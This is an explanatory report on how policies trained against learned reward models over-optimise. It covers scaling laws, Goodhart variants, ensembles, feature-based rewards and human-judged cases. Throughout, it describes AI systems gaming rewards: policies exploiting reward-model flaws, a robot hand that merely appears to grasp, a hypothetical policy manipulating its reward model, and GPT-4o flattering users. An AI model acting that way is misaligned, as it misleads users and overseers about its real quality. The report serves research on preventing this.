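# Over-optimisation of learned reward models, and what feature-based rewards change

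## How a learned reward trains a policy

People cannot grade every answer a language model produces in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers improve at first, but if training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, a failure called over-optimisation.

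Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Some post-training needs no learned reward, because a program can check a sum or run code. RLHF covers tasks that can't be checked this way. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader may well prefer one but there is no answer key.

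### From comparisons to a score

In the basic pipeline, developers first train a language model to follow requests, then fit a reward model to human preferences, and finally train the language model against the reward model's score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate responses they wrote to about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The last step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses.

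A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. Where the original layer would pick the next word, the new one turns a prompt and a response into a single number. To fit that number to human choices, developers need a rule that connects two scores with the chance that a person prefers one response to the other. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For responses A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

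$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the reward model predicts that a person will choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.368$, or about 73%. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a single score has no meaning on its own. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

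Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the response the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Each comparison adjusts the weights so that the chosen response scores slightly higher relative to the rejected one.

The trained reward model is a useful predictor, but it makes many errors. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a score difference of 1 predicts a labeller's choice about as confidently as another labeller's choice does. In a separate test, reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Disagreement among labellers leaves little room for higher accuracy. But most of the project's comparisons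 used outputs from the model before reinforcement learning, which changes what the model writes.

### Raising the score

In reinforcement learning, the model under training is the policy, a rule that turns a prompt into a response. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more probable and the others less so. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Written as a formula, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score over prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ that it gives to them:

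$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

The score covers the whole response. Nothing in it indicates whether a good argument earned the points or a reassuring opening sentence did.

Best-of-n sampling raises the score with no training at all. The model writes $n$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the winner:

$$y^{*} = y_{k^{*}}, \qquad k^{*} = \arg\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,n\}} r(x,y_k)$$

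Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of responses towards those the reward model scores highly, and a larger $n$ shifts it further. Researchers often use best-of-n as a simple substitute for reinforcement learning when they study how a reward behaves under optimisation, because it avoids the many settings of a training run.

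### Measuring and limiting the change

To compare a hard push with a gentle one, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

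The logarithm compares how likely each response is under the trained policy with how likely it was under the starting policy, and the sum weights that comparison by how often the trained policy gives the response. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the trained policy often writes things that the starting policy almost never wrote.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward favours one of them. With best-of-2 sampling, the favoured output appears three times in four, and the KL divergence is about 0.13. However large $n$ becomes, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, because the procedure can at most produce the favoured output every time.

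Many papers treated the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact divergence for best-of-n. It gives about 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the model is unlikely to draw the same response twice, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

The same quantity serves as a brake. Developers subtract a KL penalty from the score, so that the policy trains on

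$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. If a response has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the deduction equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this reward, with labellers who picked the best of four responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text that the reward model saw in its own training. Ouyang and colleagues added it to InstructGPT expressly to limit over-optimisation.

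The exact solution of the penalised problem, which Beirami and colleagues restate, shows how much the penalty matters. The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score, and then rescales. Suppose two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the policy favours the better-scoring one by 2.7 to 1, or 73% to 27%, which is exactly the split that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts among people. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. The policy then almost always chooses the better-scoring response, even though more than a quarter of people would prefer the other, and it amplifies any error in the scores in the same way.

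### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy and observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone starts using them for control. This is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In RLHF, the proxy reward is the score that training raises. It stands in for the gold reward, a better but more expensive judgement. The gold reward can come from careful human ratings, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a larger reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. The proxy-gold gap is the difference between the two rewards on the same responses. Since the scores have no natural zero, researchers must put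 both rewards on one scale before subtracting.

A reward model's score can track quality at first and then stop doing so. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes this to the reward model's training data. Early in training, the policy still writes the kind of response that people compared, and a high score tends to indicate quality. Stronger optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the comparisons, where the score is little more than extrapolation. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model will reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) because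 an accident of reward-model training gave those tokens a high score.

Lambert argues that over-optimisation is unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. This is best read as a claim about what happens when a policy is optimised hard enough against that reward. Plenty of training stops earlier and improves the model. For example, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

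Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new examples of the same task. The standard test is to hold some examples back. That test does not catch over-optimisation, because the policy has learned to raise a faulty score and can do so just as well on new prompts. Overfitting can still contribute to over-optimisation, because a reward model can pick up accidental patterns in its training comparisons, which the policy can then exploit. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is performance on a finite sample.

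A policy can also fall short of its score without getting any worse. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus random noise, with the two independent, normally distributed and averaging zero. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid\text{proxy}] = \text{proxy}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

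With equal variances, a proxy reward of 2 goes with an expected gold reward of 1, and a proxy reward of 4 with an expected gold reward of 2. The gap between proxy and gold has doubled, yet the responses are better. This shortfall is called regressional Goodhart. Under these assumptions the gold reward can't fall as the proxy reward rises, so a fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they measured mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the score breaks down on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of over-optimisation compared with a falling gold reward.

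### Rewards built from features

If over-optimisation comes from properties that a reward model scores highly by accident, one response is to control which properties count. An ordinary reward model also uses features, since its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer, called activations. But nobody chose or can list what those numbers represent. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) object that such a model reduces preferences to one number, so people can't tell which factors produced it. A feature-based reward is computed from separately identified properties of a response or of a model's activations. Researchers have built three kinds.

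The most direct features are named qualities. A developer lists qualities that should matter, such as factuality, readability or excessive length, and prompts a language model to score each response on each one. The reward is a weighted sum of those scores. Go and colleagues fit the weights to human comparisons by logistic regression, which is equivalent to using the weighted sum as a response's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The human comparisons therefore determine only the weights, because the developer has already chosen the qualities.

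Sparse internal features come from the reward model's own activations. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) pass activations from a middle layer through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features, with weights fitted to ordinary comparisons. Nobody chooses the features beforehand, but people can inspect them afterwards by reading the texts that activate each one, and can raise or lower a single weight by hand.

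A reward can come from probes instead of a general preference score. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations, such as whether a claim is false. Interpretability researchers have long used probes to find out what information activations contain. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses the probes' output as a reward to train a policy to produce claims that the probes classify as factually correct.

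Go and colleagues expect named qualities to resist exploitation because people chose them as meaningful, so the reward is less likely to depend on accidental patterns. This reasoning applies more to the choice of features than to their measurement. A language model's factuality rating is still a proxy, and may rise with a confident tone as well as with accuracy. The list of qualities can also omit something people care about, which changing the weights cannot fix.

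## The experiment that measured over-optimisation with a stand-in for human judgement

Measuring over-optimisation takes many judgements, because researchers need a reliable gold reward at every stage of optimisation and for many different reward models, and the differences between neighbouring stages are small. Human ratings on that scale would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of human raters. Its scores were inexpensive enough for them to follow the gold reward well past its peak.

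### A reward model in place of people

The gold judge was the InstructGPT project's reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used a policy to generate pairs of responses to the same prompts, and in each pair labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They set aside 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies, but dropped them because they predicted the labels hardly better than chance.

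The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2B and 6B parameters, already trained to imitate human-written responses. Gao and colleagues optimised them against the proxies by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked both proxy and gold rewards. To make the scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore an improvement of half a standard deviation.

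### Two fitted laws

The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for the gold curve under each method. Both use the square root of the KL divergence, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n sampling,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

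$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty, which papers also write as $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper rise, and a larger $\beta$ means the gains shrink sooner.

The peak is where the slope reaches zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and substituting this into the law gives a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

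The coefficients in this example are made up for illustration:

| | Best-of-n, α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 0.5, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 20 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 4 | 12.2 |

A KL divergence of 4 corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. At $n = 60{,}000$ responses, the divergence is about 10 and $d$ is 3.16, so the gold reward has dropped to $3.16 \times (0.8 - 0.632)$, or 0.53. Picking the best of four or five responses gives about the same gold reward.

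Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method.

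Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a far higher divergence. A policy can change in ways that affect neither reward but still add to the divergence, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward.

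### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. This report has already discussed two of them, regressional Goodhart (selection for noise along with quality) and extremal Goodhart (a proxy that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions). One of the paper's examples of extremal Goodhart is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict wind damage as they usually do.

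Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who alters grades without teaching anything. In Gao and colleagues' example for language models, informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then adds words without adding information. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The equivalent here would be a policy that deliberately manipulated its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their laws might break down for models that could.

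They attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to noise. For independent, normally distributed noise, the regression formula estimates the gold reward by multiplying the proxy reward by a ratio of variances. Variances cannot be negative, so more noise slows the rise in gold reward but never reverses it. In the experiments, the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to $d$. If it rose by 1 for each unit of $d$, and noise and quality had equal variance, the gold reward would rise by 0.5 per unit for as long as optimisation continued. This is the first law with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$.

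A fall in the gold reward needs another explanation, such as errors that strongly favour worse responses. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, so they link $\beta$ to it. They also compare this failure to optimising a proxy that omits a relevant quality. A 2020 theorem shows that such optimisation can cause unlimited losses under certain conditions. Their explanation is plausible, but a fitted curve can't confirm it. For instance, causal Goodhart would look much like noise in these data.

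The argument also assumes that very large errors are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how heavy-tailed errors affect a KL penalty.

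Suppose that the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy that gives a response with an error of 1,000 once in a thousand times raises its average score by 1, at a KL divergence of only about 0.006. If it gives a response with an error of a million once in a million times, the average still rises by 1, but the divergence drops to about 0.00001. Such a policy incurs almost no penalty, though its responses are on average no better than at the start. When errors are independent and have light tails, as in a normal distribution, Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality instead rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper bound.

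Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, using random text and text written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores, and found that a policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would reach a KL divergence of 13 for a gain in reward of less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for over-optimisation in models like these. They add that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice, so the explanation that Gao and colleagues prefer remains possible.

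### What moved the peak

Larger reward models delayed and softened the decline, but no size tested removed it. With the policy fixed at 1.2B parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues found that both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of reward model size. For reinforcement learning, they could fit the results with $\alpha$ constant across all sizes and only $\beta$ falling. If $\beta$ does reflect behaviour on unfamiliar responses, larger reward models were more reliable on those responses. The smooth trend also let them predict the peak gold reward for a given reward model size.

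More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a penalty of 0.693 per comparison, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models generally improved faster beyond the threshold, but the threshold wasn't much lower for them. Other experiments inside OpenAI had contradicted this last result, so the researchers suspected that it might be peculiar to their set-up.

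Policy size affected over-optimisation less than expected, given that a more capable policy might find a reward model's flaws sooner. The 6B policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation than the 1.2B policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

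In this experiment, the KL penalty usually added to limit over-optimisation had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

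They also used their law to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model partway through. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and that the coefficients stay the same in every round. Adding up the rounds gives

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The extra gain is $\beta d\log k$, and the shortfall due to noise remains. The formula also implies that the peak gold reward is proportional to $k$. With the coefficients in the table, four rounds would raise the peak from 0.90 to about 3.6 standard deviations. That is a lot to expect from three new reward models. Gao and colleagues did not test the result, and they say it can hold only up to some number of rounds.

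### A gold judge with its own errors

The experiment measures how far a proxy's scores differ from the gold model's. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that it can't measure how far the gold model's scores differ from what people want. Human labels can also differ from what people want. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

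One of the paper's samples illustrates the difficulty. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34, as one would expect from over-optimisation. But the best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the correct answer. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions are noisier than averages over many, but most people would still rate "A sponge" above the sentence about potholes.

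The gold model and its proxies also belonged to the same family, GPT-3, so they may have shared errors. Shared errors would not appear in the gap between their scores, so the experiment could understate over-optimisation. The synthetic labels were also more consistent than human ones, because they always favoured the response with the higher gold score, whereas people often disagree. All the reported results came from the InstructGPT setting, although the researchers saw similar-looking curves with WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser.

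### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). They treat optimisation as picking the best from a set of responses whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ such responses beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Since best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of roughly $\log N - 1$, this explains why gains at first grow with the square root of the divergence.

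The data set a second ceiling. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and carry no information about any others. If a fraction $p$ of those responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy is in effect choosing among at most $2pM$ candidates. For a KL divergence of at most $K$, the possible gain is therefore

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let the KL divergence grow in line with $\log(pM)$. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. The advice is hard to apply directly because $p$ is a simplification that nobody can measure from a dataset.

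To test the rule, they used a 70B gold reward model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest proxy, the proposed formula, based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. When the researchers added noise to this proxy's labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than the proposed formula. These results strongly support very slow growth but give weaker support for the exact square root, although results from the larger proxies favour it.

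The rule limits how far optimisation can raise the true reward, but it doesn't explain why that reward later falls. The ideal proxy in the proof gives the correct average reward for everything the comparisons reveal, so the true reward of a policy optimised against it would level off and never fall. Trained reward models make mistakes that this ideal proxy doesn't. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted existing responses without training a policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

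### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the fact that the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts people's choices.

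Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation still occurs without a proxy reward model. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, most models did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

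The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve in $d$, but they don't show which of these two formulas is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the comparisons, which many different policies can fit equally well. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. A policy fits these best by treating A and B alike. It can give each of them half the probability, or it can give both almost none and put nearly all of it on C, which nobody has judged. The DPO penalty is the same in either case. Real datasets cover a tiny share of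 possible responses, so training can move probability to many unjudged responses like C. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to responses outside the data.

### Ensembles as a remedy

A high score can be one reward model's mistake, so a developer can train several and distrust scores on which they disagree. This does not require naming or identifying any features. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeating the design of Gao and colleagues with a 7B gold model, a 1.4B policy and ensembles of five proxy reward models. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

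Suppose that four proxies give a response 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a second response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, but its lowest score is 1, below the second response's 1.5. The variance of the first response's scores is 4, so subtracting half the variance from the mean leaves 0, while the second response stays at 1.5 because its scores don't vary. A single faulty proxy can therefore change which response is chosen under the mean without changing the choice under the two cautious rules.

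Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$ with either cautious rule, but averaging the ensemble's rewards led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

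Disagreement reveals an error only if some members of the ensemble don't share it. The five proxies in that experiment came from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of their last layer and the order of their training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much shared pretraining matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses more than half the time on both tasks reported. Reward models that shared their pretraining overrated each other's choices.

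Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Neither kind stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all the members shared. Policies rewarded for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those rewarded for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants rewarded for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. Because the study used human preference data and checked the outputs for such problems, its more cautious verdict is the better guide to practice. Go and colleagues later applied the experimental design of Gao and colleagues to a reward built from named qualities.

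### Judges that write out their reasoning

Some newer reward models are language models that compare two responses and write a verdict, often after some written reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested whether this reasoning improves the reward. The task was writing short stories. The gold judge was a 32B model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters, some of which reasoned before answering while others only answered. Each judge then picked the better of two new stories at every step of online DPO.

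At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak gold score. Accuracy did not reliably predict policy quality even among versions of the same reasoning judge. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

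Over-optimisation is clear in one run, where a 4B policy trained by a 4B reasoning judge reached its highest gold rating, 803, at step 320. By step 460, its rating under its own judge had risen from 1,808 to 1,972, but its gold rating had fallen to 502. These are Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The 301-point drop means that, under the gold judge, the final policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with the step-320 version. Across the eight settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others.

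Policy size also mattered more than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Under a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. This is consistent with stronger policies finding a judge's weaknesses sooner. But under answer-only judges, larger policies did better. The comparison is also inexact because these peaks are measured in training steps, while Gao and colleagues used KL divergence.

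This result does not establish that reasoning itself is harmful. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold judge was an answer-only model from the same family, Qwen3, so it may have favoured judges that resembled it. Raychev and colleagues had another, larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies at their gold peaks. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 pairs, which is close to chance. When policy and judge both had 4B parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side's peak began with the same line.

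## Two cases judged by people: summaries in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2025

Gao and colleagues used a reward model as their gold judge, so their curves can't show whether people would have seen the same decline. In a smaller, earlier experiment that OpenAI ran in 2020, human judges did see it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users. That episode resembles over-optimisation, but the published evidence is much weaker.

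### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To find out how far they could optimise a policy before the reward became useless, they took a 1.3B-parameter reward model trained on about 47,000 human comparisons and used PPO to optimise a range of policies against it, each with a different KL penalty. Penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19, and one policy reached 250. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with a fixed standard, the summaries that the posters had written themselves. Differences between the reward model's scores convert into predicted win rates, so the predictions can be compared directly with the labellers' choices.

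Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them, so that higher scores went with worse summaries. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's blog post about the project, reports that the best summaries had predicted rewards at about the 99th percentile of those for human-written summaries.

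The reward model's training data help to explain this. Fewer than 6% of its comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had a KL divergence of only 1.8. The most heavily selected summaries in the data were each the best of 63, which corresponds to a divergence of about 3.2. A policy with a divergence of 250 was writing a kind of text that no labeller had compared. Gao and colleagues later called this situation extremal Goodhart.

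The over-optimised policy wrote strange summaries, using a template that scored well on almost any subject. In one post, a 28-year-old wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", claims damage to his fitness "both personally and academically", and ends with a crude demand for a change of "policy". In the summary of a post about a broken fridge, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair, and the last words are "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that such summaries still convey the rough gist of the post.

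The pleas for help may come from the mix of posts in the data. About two-thirds were about relationships, and many of those posters wanted advice. The researchers also tested their reward models on a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries, a 1.3B reward model preferred the original summary only 34% of the time, while a 6.7B model preferred it 75% of the time. But when the choice was between a post's title and the same title repeated twice, the 6.7B model chose the single title only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the 1.3B model.

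When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to raise ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models, so a proxy doesn't have to be a learned model to fail in this way. They also found that, at the same average reward, labellers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally, although PPO had moved further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found much the same pattern using a synthetic judge instead of people, which makes that judge more credible on this point.

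The project's final policies stopped at divergences of 14 and 18, far short of 250. Labellers preferred the larger policy's summaries to the authors' own about 70% of the time, or 65% after an adjustment for length. The researchers trained these policies against newer reward models, for which they had collected roughly 17,600 more comparisons. About 12,000 of these involved summaries from policies optimised against the older reward model, so the newer models' training data included the kind of text that optimisation produces.

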